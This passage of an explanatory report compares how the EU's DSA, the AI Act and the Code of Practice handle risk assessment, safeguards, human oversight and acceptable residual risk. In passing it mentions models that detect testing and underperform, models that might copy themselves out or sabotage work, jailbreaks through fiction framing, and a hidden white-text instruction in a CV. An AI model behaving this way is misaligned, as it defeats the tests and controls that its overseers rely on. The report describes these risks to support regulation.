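A provider must complete the full process before it puts a model on the market, and repeat it when something undermines its reasons for treating the risks as acceptable, such as a serious incident, a new tool that extends what the model can do, or a better testing method. For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable replacement is due in less than a month. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests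 at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training. Platforms have no comparable duty to test between their yearly assessments, apart from the rule on critical new functions.

### How platforms rate risk in practice

The DSA does not prescribe a scale for rating severity and probability. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares how social media companies rated both in their 2024 reports. In the table, a dash marks details that Watolla does not give.

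| Company | What severity includes | Severity levels | What probability includes | Probability levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Scope, whether the harm can be repaired | No scale | Likelihood, frequency | No scale |
| Snapchat | – | 3 | Likelihood | 3 |
| Pinterest | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| LinkedIn | – | 5 | – | 4 |
| Meta | Scope, nature of the impact, who is affected | 5 | Likelihood | – |
| TikTok | Scope, scale, nature of the impact, who is affected | 5 | Likelihood, past volume | 4 |
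| X | Scope, scale, whether the harm can be repaired | 5 | – | 4 |

The components of a rating scale matter as much as its number of levels. Meta and TikTok consider who is affected, so a harm to children can rate higher than the same harm to adults. Google and X instead consider whether anyone can repair the damage. An intimate image of a teenager that has spread too widely to remove would count as severe under either approach, though for different reasons. The two approaches could rate other harms several levels apart.

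Ratings for illegal content are hard to compare even when companies publish them. Pinterest rated illegal content as a whole a medium risk, with a probability of 2 ("possible") and a severity of 3 ("significant"). Facebook rated types of illegal content separately, with child sexual abuse material at level 5, hate speech at 4 and intellectual property violations at 2, then rated all three at 2 after accounting for its safeguards. These figures do not show which service is safer. It is also unclear what "possible" refers to. Some illegal content is almost certain to appear on a service with at least 45 million monthly users, so Pinterest must have meant something larger, such as illegal content spreading widely.

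Ratings are also hard to compare from one year to the next. Bernard found that in 2025 many platforms were still changing their categories, data and the weight they gave to existing safeguards, and that none fully disclosed its calculations. A lower rating can therefore result from a safer service or only from a change in method. CERRE's *Cross-cutting Issues for DSA Systemic Risk Management* (2024) had recommended that platforms report the same measures every year, so that each round could build on the one before. CERRE is a research centre whose members include regulators and some of the companies concerned, such as Google and Amazon.

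The Board has not filled the gap. Watolla criticised its first overview for summarising the platforms' reports instead of comparing their methods, and most of that criticism still applies. In the second overview, the Board follows the order of Article 34 without ranking the risks, and declines to call any safeguard a "best" or even a "good" practice. Watolla's complaint that the Board covered only harms that had already occurred is less convincing, because it appears to rest on a misreading of a sentence in which the Board excluded such harms.

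### Why a single score misleads

Risk managers often multiply the probability rating by the severity rating. On a five-by-five matrix, a rare catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic (probability 1, severity 5) scores 5. A frequent nuisance, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours (probability 5, severity 1), gets the same score, so a company could give both risks the same priority.

Multiplying the levels can also put risks in the wrong order, because the levels are ranks, not amounts. For example, if each level stands for ten times as much as the one below it, probability runs from 1 in 10,000 a year at level 1 to near certainty at level 5, and severity runs from 10 people harmed to 100,000.

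| Risk | Probability × severity | Score | Average number of people harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 1 × 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Frequent nuisance | 5 × 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Middling risk | 3 × 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Smaller risk | 2 × 3 | 6 | 1 |

The middling risk scores almost twice as high as the catastrophe, although both have the same average harm. The smaller risk has a tenth of that average harm but also scores higher than the catastrophe.

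Uncertainty makes this worse for rare events. A company can count frequent, minor harms, but it has little data to tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-1,000 chance. Moving the catastrophe from probability level 1 to level 2 only doubles its score, from 5 to 10, while the average harm rises tenfold. Readers learn more when the probability and severity ratings are reported separately, with the range of probabilities or number of people each level stands for. The Code allows providers to report this way but does not require it.

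### Bad users or bad design

A rating also depends on what the company thinks causes the harm. In *From first to second iteration* (2026), two advocacy networks, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined how platforms explain risks to elections and public debate. They compared the reports published in late 2025 with those from a year earlier, and scored five companies from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong) on four benchmarks.

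| Benchmark | Meta | Google | LinkedIn | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines its own design as a source of risk | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Looks at public debate broadly, not only at elections | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Lets outsiders judge whether safeguards work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is open about its staff and the effect of consultation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No company scored above 3 ("limited") on anything, and the two groups found little real progress since the previous round. Platforms still mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign influence campaigns and networks of fake accounts. They acknowledged that ranking algorithms and advertising incentives can contribute, but rarely examined them as main causes. Google discussed its recommender systems mainly to state that they work safely. TikTok described its own more clearly and accepted that content can spread too fast, but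 disclosed no studies or negative findings. LinkedIn considered whether its design makes harm worse and largely concluded that its professional character protects it.

Watolla quotes X's 2024 report, which describes the service as one that "bad actors can misuse", as they do other platforms. Even where a platform does examine its design, it may not show that its remedy works. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) notes that YouTube considered whether its features could cause behavioural addiction in children and referred to tools that limit screen time, but did not describe whether those tools reduce the risk. According to documents released in US litigation and cited by KGI, TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect on problematic use by minors.

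Bad actors are often partly to blame for a risk, but the platform's own design can add to it. Suppose a network of fake accounts posts a false claim about a polling station. Perhaps 10,000 people might see it if the platform showed posts in chronological order, but two million might if its algorithm favours posts that provoke angry replies. The network is responsible for the lie, but the algorithm, which the platform controls, accounts for most of its reach. If the assessment covers only the fake accounts, the platform will remove more accounts and leave the ranking unchanged.

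The study's scores deserve some caution. The two groups published the questions behind each benchmark but no rule for turning the answers into a number, so their scale shares some weaknesses with the platforms' scales. They also started from the view that design is a major cause of harm and examined only one of the four risk areas. Their strongest finding does not depend on the scores, and anyone can check it by reading the reports. None of the companies published figures on how far its algorithms amplify political content or on the range of views its users see, and none compared its safeguards with alternatives.

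### What AI providers can measure

AI companies have the same incentive to blame their users, and the Code only partly counters it. Three of the four specified risks mainly concern what a model enables someone else to do, and only loss of control mainly concerns the model's own behaviour. But the Code also lists the model's own tendencies as possible sources of risk, including deception, discriminatory bias and resistance to changes in its goals, so a provider that follows the Code has to look for causes in its own product. Providers of high-risk systems will have less room to blame others, because Article 9 starts with the risks that arise when customers use the system as intended.

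Model evaluations can give AI providers firmer evidence than the platforms published. A provider can run the same test on old and new models, with and without safeguards, before releasing the new one. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability. Liberties and its partner could not find a similar comparison in any platform's report. Samwald and colleagues also require evaluations to be reproducible and to match the skills and tools of the attackers in the scenario. If the scenario involves a professional team with its own software, having a novice type one question into a chatbot would not be an adequate test.

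This advantage comes partly from disclosure. Platforms can also run experiments, such as showing some users a different ranking and measuring what changes. The DSA does not expressly require them to publish the results, but a provider that signs the Code must give the AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk.

The evidence is strongest for abilities that a provider can test in isolation, such as finding flaws in software. It is weaker for harmful manipulation, the specified risk most like those of the platforms. An experiment can show that a chatbot changes the minds of 5 in 100 volunteers, but the effect on an election depends on how many voters use it, who is trying to influence them and how the other side responds. A low score is also hard to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested and underperform. The Code requires evaluators to minimise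 the chance of this, though they cannot rule it out.

For harms that depend on how a system is used, scenarios may help more than another rating scale. *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, by Jóźwiak, describes a 2025 workshop where some researchers and campaigners proposed imagining in detail how a technology could cause harm in a particular social setting, to find risks that existing data would miss. The Code already requires scenarios for AI models, but lets each provider decide how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It also sets no common scale for the final estimate, so after equally careful tests on similar models, one provider could report a risk as "moderate" and another could report it as a 2% chance of 100 million euros in damage.

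## Which safeguards the laws require and how they combine

Once a company has identified and rated its risks, it must reduce them. The safeguards EU law requires for this fall into four kinds. *Transparency* gives people information they can act on. *Safety* measures change the product or service so that it does less harm. *Oversight* enables a person to notice and correct mistakes. *Institutional* safeguards give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to manage risk. The laws do not use this classification, and some duties fit more than one kind, but it is useful for comparing the three regimes.

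| | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act: high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Clear terms (Art. 14), reasons for removing content (17), explanation of recommender systems (27), archive of advertisements (39), public risk reports (42) | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model (53) | Logs (12), instructions for deployers (13), notice to people affected by certain decisions (26) |
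| **Safety** | Mitigation measures that fit the risks (35) | Risk mitigation and cybersecurity (55); the Code's safety and security commitments | Risk management (9), data quality (10), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) |
| **Oversight** | Qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints (20) | No general duty to have people review outputs; tracking of serious incidents (55) | Design that allows human oversight (14), competent people to carry it out (26) |
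| **Institutional** | Independent compliance function and duties for top management (41) | The Code's commitment on responsibility for systemic risk | Quality management system (17), monitoring after sale (72) |
| **Applies** | Already | Already | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (products) |

For general-purpose models, the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 14's human oversight requirement, probably because a model has no single use. A recruiter can review a shortlist produced by a hiring system, but nobody can review everything that millions of people ask a model to write.

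### What each kind needs from the others

The instructions for a CV-sorting tool might warn that it scores people with career breaks too low. The warning helps an applicant only if the recruiter reads it, can tell which candidates took a break, and is allowed to depart from the tool's ranking. Similarly, a parent who learns that a platform recommends harmful videos needs a setting that stops the recommendations.

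Safety measures can work without anyone's attention, which makes them the most dependable protection against harms the designer foresaw, but they are less effective against unforeseen ones. For example, many platforms find child abuse images by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. The method is fast and accurate for copies but misses new images, so platforms also need user reports and trained staff.

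A human reviewer with enough time can catch problems the designer missed. If 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter has ten hours, each application gets only 18 seconds. The recruiter also needs permission to overrule the tool, and an employer who bought it to save money may not want the recruiter to do so often.

Institutional safeguards protect people indirectly, by determining whether the recruiter gets ten hours or a hundred and whether the engineer who finds a flaw can delay a launch.

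The high-risk rules connect all four kinds of safeguards in a loop. The system records events automatically, the deployer uses the logs to monitor the system and reports problems, and the provider uses what it learns to update its risk management. If the deployer never looks at the logs, the provider may go on believing that its safeguards work.

### Article 35: a menu for platforms

Article 35 of the DSA requires measures "tailored to the specific systemic risks" that the platform has identified, in the wording that Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA* reproduces. It then lists eleven measures that a platform may take where they apply:

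- changes to the service: its design, its algorithms and its advertising systems
- changes to the rules: the terms and conditions, and the process of content moderation
- changes in the company: better internal processes, testing and supervision
- cooperation: with trusted flaggers (organisations with recognised expertise in reporting illegal content) and dispute settlement bodies, and with other platforms through codes of conduct and crisis protocols
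- help for users: awareness campaigns, protection for children such as age verification, and clear markings on deepfakes

The list has no order of preference. A platform whose ranking algorithm spreads falsehoods could respond with a media literacy campaign and leave the algorithm unchanged, but it would have to argue that the campaign was effective.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined the available risk assessments and audit reports in *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (2025). It found that many platforms go through the article's eleven measures as a checklist and conclude that they comply, although the article does not require them to use the list this way. One platform declared its measures reasonable, proportionate and effective for every risk, with little evidence of the criteria it used.

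The measures companies report vary widely in how much they rely on the user to act. According to the European Board for Digital Services, some platforms turn off autoplay for minors or keep minors' locations private by default. Some have raised the minimum age for livestreaming from 13 to 16. These measures protect teenagers who never open the settings menu, while screen-time reminders depend on the teenager choosing to stop.

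The best measure also depends on the service. Some marketplaces require sellers to prove they are registered with a public authority, and hire outside firms to check samples of live listings. Some pornographic sites verify the identity, age and consent of everyone in an uploaded video. Search engines can rank a harmful page lower and put an official source above it, which is less intrusive than removing the page.

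### Article 9: design first, warnings last

For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act does set an order. Article 9(5), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, requires the provider to ensure three things when it chooses its measures:

1. It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
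2. It applies mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, to risks that it cannot eliminate.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

Product safety engineers have long worked in this order. A guard over a saw blade protects a tired worker who has forgotten the training, while a warning sign does not.

The provider of the CV-sorting tool could start by training it on data that does not penalise career breaks. If the tool still penalised them to some extent, the provider could add a control that sends every low-scoring application with a career break to a recruiter instead of allowing automatic rejection. It would rely on the instructions and a training session for recruiters only after taking these steps. Starting with the training session would save money, but applicants would then depend on every recruiter at every customer to correct for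 the penalty.

The weak point in Article 9 is the phrase "technically feasible". The provider knows the system best and is the first to judge what is feasible, so it may be tempted to describe an expensive redesign as infeasible. Article 9 does not mention cost, which gives a regulator some grounds to object.

Articles 10 and 15 specify much of what good design requires. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for and correct biases likely to cause discrimination. The data must suit the place and setting where the system is used, so applications to American banks might not be suitable training data for a tool used in Portuguese hospitals.

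Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and guard against feedback loops, which could arise if the CV tool kept learning from the candidates it had recommended. The provider must also protect the system against attacks, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text on a white page to rank that CV first.

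The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. Teichmann points out that it sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy, which leaves developers to set those thresholds at first, and standards bodies and regulators to do so later.

### The Code's safeguards for models

Article 55 sets out brief duties to mitigate systemic risks and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice turns these into separate commitments on safety and security.

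The safety commitment covers measures at every stage of a model's life. A provider can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group of vetted users. The Code does not require every measure for every model, but the chosen set must be appropriate to the risk and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

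The measures have different weaknesses. Users can sometimes get around a model's refusal by presenting the request as fiction. A separate filter can block requests that the model fails to refuse, but it may also block a doctor who asks about the same toxin a poisoner would. Removing material from the training data permanently removes some of the model's knowledge, even for users with legitimate reasons to want it.

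If a provider publishes a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The provider then has to rely mostly on filtering the training data and testing the model before release.

Security is partly a safety measure because stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it. The Code requires the provider to state which attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders and its own staff, and to protect the model's parameters accordingly. Its provisions on insider threats also cover the model itself, which might try to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage the work. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

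The AI Act's ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026 and goes further than the Code in judging safeguards by their results. It covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that produce it as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list much the same techniques as the Code, from data cleaning and refusal training to filters and abuse detection. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider that used every listed technique would still fall short if users could easily produce the material.

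### Human oversight and the evidence on it

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
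- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions giving these people enough time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

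A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, asylum or border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in these fields.

Recent experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers correct AI errors reliably. The one most relevant to the AI Act is reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's research service. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, in Italy and Germany, to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to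 follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the study identified a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations across 1,526 scenarios, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The CVs were equally good, and names and memberships signalled each candidate's race. People who had no AI or an unbiased one chose candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

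This is strong evidence that AI advice shifts people's choices, but weaker evidence that people miss the AI's errors. The candidates were equally qualified, so a participant could follow the AI without picking a worse one. The bias showed up only across many decisions, which an individual recruiter would rarely see together. That is a problem for oversight under Article 14, because a reviewer who checks one application at a time may have no way to notice discrimination.

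Doctors have a better chance of spotting an error, since a diagnosis can be plainly wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 doctors, all trained in the use of AI, each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others.

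If those doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with sound AI advice, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, so they must have resisted much of the bad advice. The trial was small, and written cases lack the tests and colleagues that a hospital offers, but the participants were trained professionals working in their own field.

The 2026 amendment also changed Article 4 of the AI Act, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26 still sets a stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but training evidently does not remove automation bias.

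Before relying on human reviewers, a provider should therefore measure how many errors they catch. It could plant known mistakes among real cases, or have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. The Act arguably requires some measurement of this kind, because Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in that part of the Act, including effective human oversight.

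Platforms rely on human judgment too, mostly in content moderation. Article 20 of the DSA bars them from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone. But human moderators also make mistakes. Platforms told the European Board for Digital Services that even trained moderators have cultural and political biases and limited resources.

### Who is responsible inside the company

The three regimes differ most clearly in how far they separate the people who manage risk from those who build and sell the product.

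Article 41 of the DSA requires every very large platform to have a compliance function independent of its operations. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to top management and can raise concerns with them. The company cannot remove the head without top management's approval. The compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies all its systemic risks and takes adequate measures against them, and they organise the yearly audit. Top management must approve the company's risk policies, review them at least once a year, and devote enough time and resources to managing risk.

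Article 41 does not expressly let the head of compliance stop a launch. Suppose the head of compliance warns that a new feed will expose teenagers to content about self-harm, while the product team expects the feed to increase viewing time by 10%. Top management hears both views and decides whether to launch. Article 41 makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody told them about the risk, which may be its most useful effect.

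The Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles, in an arrangement similar to the one banks use. A person or body, such as a board risk committee, must oversee the whole process. Executives such as the heads of research and product must manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor them, and may not also run research or product development. Internal auditors or outside assessors report to the board on whether the arrangement works.

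The Code also covers company culture. It suggests, for example, that providers reward staff in ways that discourage excessive risk-taking and survey them anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns. Providers must not retaliate against employees who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. This could matter more than the company's formal structure, because a few engineers may be the first to see a dangerous result.

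Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. The provider must document how it designs, tests and changes the AI system, manages data, monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents, and which managers and staff are responsible for each task. The article does not require the person who judges the risks to be independent of the person who sells the product.

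Size partly explains the difference. A company with 45 million users can afford a separate compliance department, whereas a six-person start-up that makes a hiring tool may have one person who writes the code, tests it and talks to customers. Article 17 lets providers adapt the quality management system to the size of their organisation, as long as they maintain the level of protection the Act requires. Applicants rejected by a small firm's tool get less protection from the firm's internal structure, so they depend more on the product requirements and on outside checks.

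### When one safeguard undermines another

A platform that removes more illegal content will usually also remove more lawful content. Suppose users publish a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. An automated filter finds 95% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It will flag 950 illegal posts and 9,990 lawful ones, more than ten lawful posts for each illegal one. Human reviewers could clear most of the lawful posts, but checking every flagged post at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours of work a day.

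People can also misuse safeguards against others. The European Board for Digital Services describes campaigns in which many users report the same lawful post to get it removed, and false copyright claims that silence a critic or a competitor. Withholding advertising income can restrict speech less visibly, because creators who depend on it may avoid subjects that could cost them money. Weak moderation also restricts speech, because women in public life may stop posting if the platform does nothing about harassment.

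In a CV-sorting tool, a measure against bias may cost accuracy. Imagine 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job, with 100 qualified people in each group. The provider can use the same cut-off score for everyone or lower it for women:

| | Same cut-off | Lower cut-off for women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men on the shortlist | 80 | 80 |
| Qualified women on the shortlist | 60 | 80 |
| Unqualified men on the shortlist | 20 | 20 |
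| Unqualified women on the shortlist | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions out of 1,000 | 100 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |

With the lower cut-off, qualified women have the same chance as qualified men, but the tool makes 20 more mistakes overall. Different cut-offs for men and women could also breach equality law. Better data might avoid much of the conflict. If the tool underrates women because it was trained on data from a company that rarely hired them, more representative data could help it find more qualified women without accepting so many unqualified ones. A late repair often has greater drawbacks than a change in design, which is another reason for the order in Article 9(5).

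Testing for bias can also conflict with privacy. A provider cannot easily tell whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, allows an exception where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

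The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers their deployers and other AI systems and models. The text published by the Future of Life Institute states that this extension creates no obligation to look for bias. The ban on sharing the data protects applicants, but it may also prevent outside researchers from repeating the test.

Article 35 of the DSA requires platforms to give particular consideration to the impact of their measures on fundamental rights. Article 9(4) of the AI Act requires providers to consider how its requirements interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Neither article specifies how much of one good a company may give up for another.

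The Oversight Board proposes borrowing a method from international human rights law. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A platform would therefore have to ask whether a warning screen or reduced visibility could achieve the same aim as deleting a post. It would then check a sample of real decisions and compare results across languages and dialects.

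The proposal would improve on an assessment that declares every measure proportionate. Google already uses parts of the test in two of the 40 risk statements on which it bases its assessments. However, the method suits decisions about posts better than decisions about design. Turning off autoplay for children does not remove anyone's speech. It mainly costs the company revenue, and the test does not help weigh that loss against children's sleep.

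### The Board's reports and the case for benchmarks

Article 35(2) of the DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them.

The first report appeared on 18 November 2025. It drew on the platforms' own assessments, audits and transparency reports, and on independent research and civil society contributions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, which reproduces the EU's announcement. The announcement emphasised risks to mental health and minors, and the effects of generative AI. Among the safeguards, it highlighted automated systems that detect emojis used as code for illegal drugs.

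The report treated AI in content moderation as potentially both a risk and a safeguard. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, also notes how often it warned against over-moderation. He reads this as a tactical reply to US government accusations that the DSA amounts to censorship. That may well explain the emphasis, but over-moderation is a real risk, as the arithmetic of automated filters shows.

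Watolla criticised the report for listing measures without considering whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, which are the conditions in Article 35. She also found gaps in the list. The Board highlighted the spread of false information during crises but left out the crisis protocols that LinkedIn, TikTok and X had described as a response.

Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes the Board's report as finding the platforms' measures effective. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the Board declined to identify best or even good practices and stated that it was not assessing compliance.

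The second report, of July 2026, still makes no such judgments, but it explains why a list of common measures is poor evidence of what works. A measure may be widespread because it is cheap or easy to introduce. A company may also mention a measure without applying it in a way that reduces the risk. The Board gives the example of screen-time tools, whose presence does not show that they have any effect. It promises to identify best practices in later editions, drawing on enforcement decisions and research. The Board's caution is understandable while investigations continue, because a platform could cite its praise as a defence. But the companies have now completed several rounds of assessments without the comparison that Article 35(2) was meant to give them.

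Benchmarks could fill part of the gap. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) describes work at CERRE to define what "good" looks like for each area of risk and choose data to measure it. In her first detailed proposal, on terrorist content, Broughton Micova argues that platforms need targets for preventing users' exposure to it, balanced by targets for protecting fundamental rights, and should be open about their dealings with police and other authorities.

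The valuable part of the idea is that the targets balance each other. If the only target were that no more than one view in 100,000 should be of terrorist content, a platform could meet it by deleting every video that shows an armed man, including news reports and evidence of war crimes. A second target, for example that no more than 2 in 100 removals should be wrong in any language, would expose these wrongful removals.

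Broughton Micova compared the first published assessments and audits with her benchmarks and could not tell whether the companies had set any targets for fundamental rights. The audits of Meta and Google mentioned benchmarks for enforcing the companies' terms in a way that respects rights, but these were intentions and definitions. She saw reason to think firmer expectations would have an effect, since Meta had added missing accuracy figures after its auditors objected.

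A common benchmark that suits a video platform may make little sense for a marketplace. A public authority that set an error rate for removing speech would also be making the kind of decision that Eder wants to keep away from the state. An independent reviewer would have to check a sample of removals in every language the platform serves, since a company that assesses its own decisions could meet the error-rate target by rarely admitting a mistake.

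## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Safeguards rarely remove a risk entirely, so somebody has to decide when a company has done enough. In all three regimes, the company decides first, and an authority may overrule it later. The tests it must apply differ considerably across the regimes.

### Three tests

The amended Article 9(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take measures that leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as training data with unfairly low ratings for women. The article does not specify who decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the provider runs the risk management process, so the decision falls to the provider.

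*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into three questions for companies that use language models in hiring: how they define "acceptable residual risk", what residual risk each hazard leaves, and why that risk is acceptable. The first question is the hardest because the Act does not define the term.

The overall judgment matters because small risks add up. Suppose a hiring tool has five separate flaws, each of which causes it to wrongly reject 0.3% of applicants. A provider that tolerates up to 0.5% per flaw would accept all five, although together they could cause the tool to wrongly reject 1.5%.

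Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, so the assessment could omit a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, even though that risk needs a decision more than any other. The recruitment questions sensibly include one about foreseeable risks that the company cannot reasonably mitigate, because an "overall" residual risk would mean little if the provider left them out.

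The Code of Practice has the most demanding procedure, and it already applies to the model providers that signed it. A provider must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk in advance, usually as levels of capability, and justify them. It must add a safety margin for what its assessment may have missed, such as abilities the testers failed to draw out. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the provider may not release the model or keep it in use until it has reduced the risk.

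Suppose a model could help criminals attack hospital networks, and its provider decided before testing to accept a success rate of at most 5% for such attacks. Tests put the rate at 4%, but the provider adds 2 percentage points for abilities the testers may have missed. The total of 6% exceeds the limit, so the provider cannot release the model without better safeguards. However, the provider chooses both the limit and the margin, and could have set the limit at 7% if it badly wanted to release the model. Fixing the limit before testing at least makes it awkward to change once the results are in. Article 55 contains no explicit acceptance test, so providers that have not signed the Code do not face one.

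Article 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation. This standard applies to the measures, and the DSA sets no maximum level of remaining risk. If a platform cut teenagers' views of videos promoting extreme dieting from 1 million a week to 300,000, the measure would clearly be effective. The Commission could object that another reasonable measure would have cut views to 100,000, but it could not point to a number above which the risk is unacceptable.

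| | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act: high-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Mitigation is reasonable, proportionate and effective | Under the Code, the risk meets acceptance criteria with a safety margin | The residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system is acceptable |
| **Who sets the limit** | Nobody | The provider, in advance | The provider |
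| **If the test fails** | The platform must improve its measures | The provider may not release the model or keep it in use | The system does not meet the requirements for sale |
| **Applies** | Already | Already | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (products) |

### What layers of safeguards leave behind

Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through a hiring tool in a year, and the tool alone would wrongly reject 2% of them, or 2,000 people. The provider redesigns the tool and removes 60% of the errors, which leaves 800. Recruiters then review the rejections. If they catch half of the remaining errors, 400 people are still wrongly rejected. If they mostly defer to the tool, as people did in the experiments on human review, and catch only 10%, the number is 720.

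The general formula multiplies the inherent risk by the share of errors that each layer lets through:

R = R₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here R₀ is the inherent risk, R is the residual risk, and p₁ to pₙ are the shares that get past each of the n layers. With good reviewers, R is 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 400, and with deferential ones it is 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 720. By this formula, four mediocre layers that each miss half the errors would together let through only about 6% of them, which is why stacking safeguards is appealing.

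The result is correct only if each share describes the errors that reach that layer. Testing each layer separately is easier, but the formula then gives too low a figure when the layers have the same weakness. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 errors are obvious and occur because the software misread an unusual file layout. The other 800 are subtle and occur because the tool undervalues careers with long breaks or foreign qualifications. The redesign fixes only the file problem.

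| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the original tool | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Errors that recruiters catch in a separate trial on the original tool | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors left after the redesign | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Errors left after the redesign and the review | 0 | 700 | 700 |

The trial shows that recruiters catch half of all errors, so the formula predicts that 400 will remain. In fact 700 remain, because the recruiters undervalue unusual careers much as the tool does, and the redesign has already removed the errors they were good at catching. The provider would have found this out by testing the recruiters on the redesigned tool. AI models can share weaknesses too. If a company builds a chatbot and its safety filter on the same model, one trick may defeat both.

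### Who bears the remaining errors

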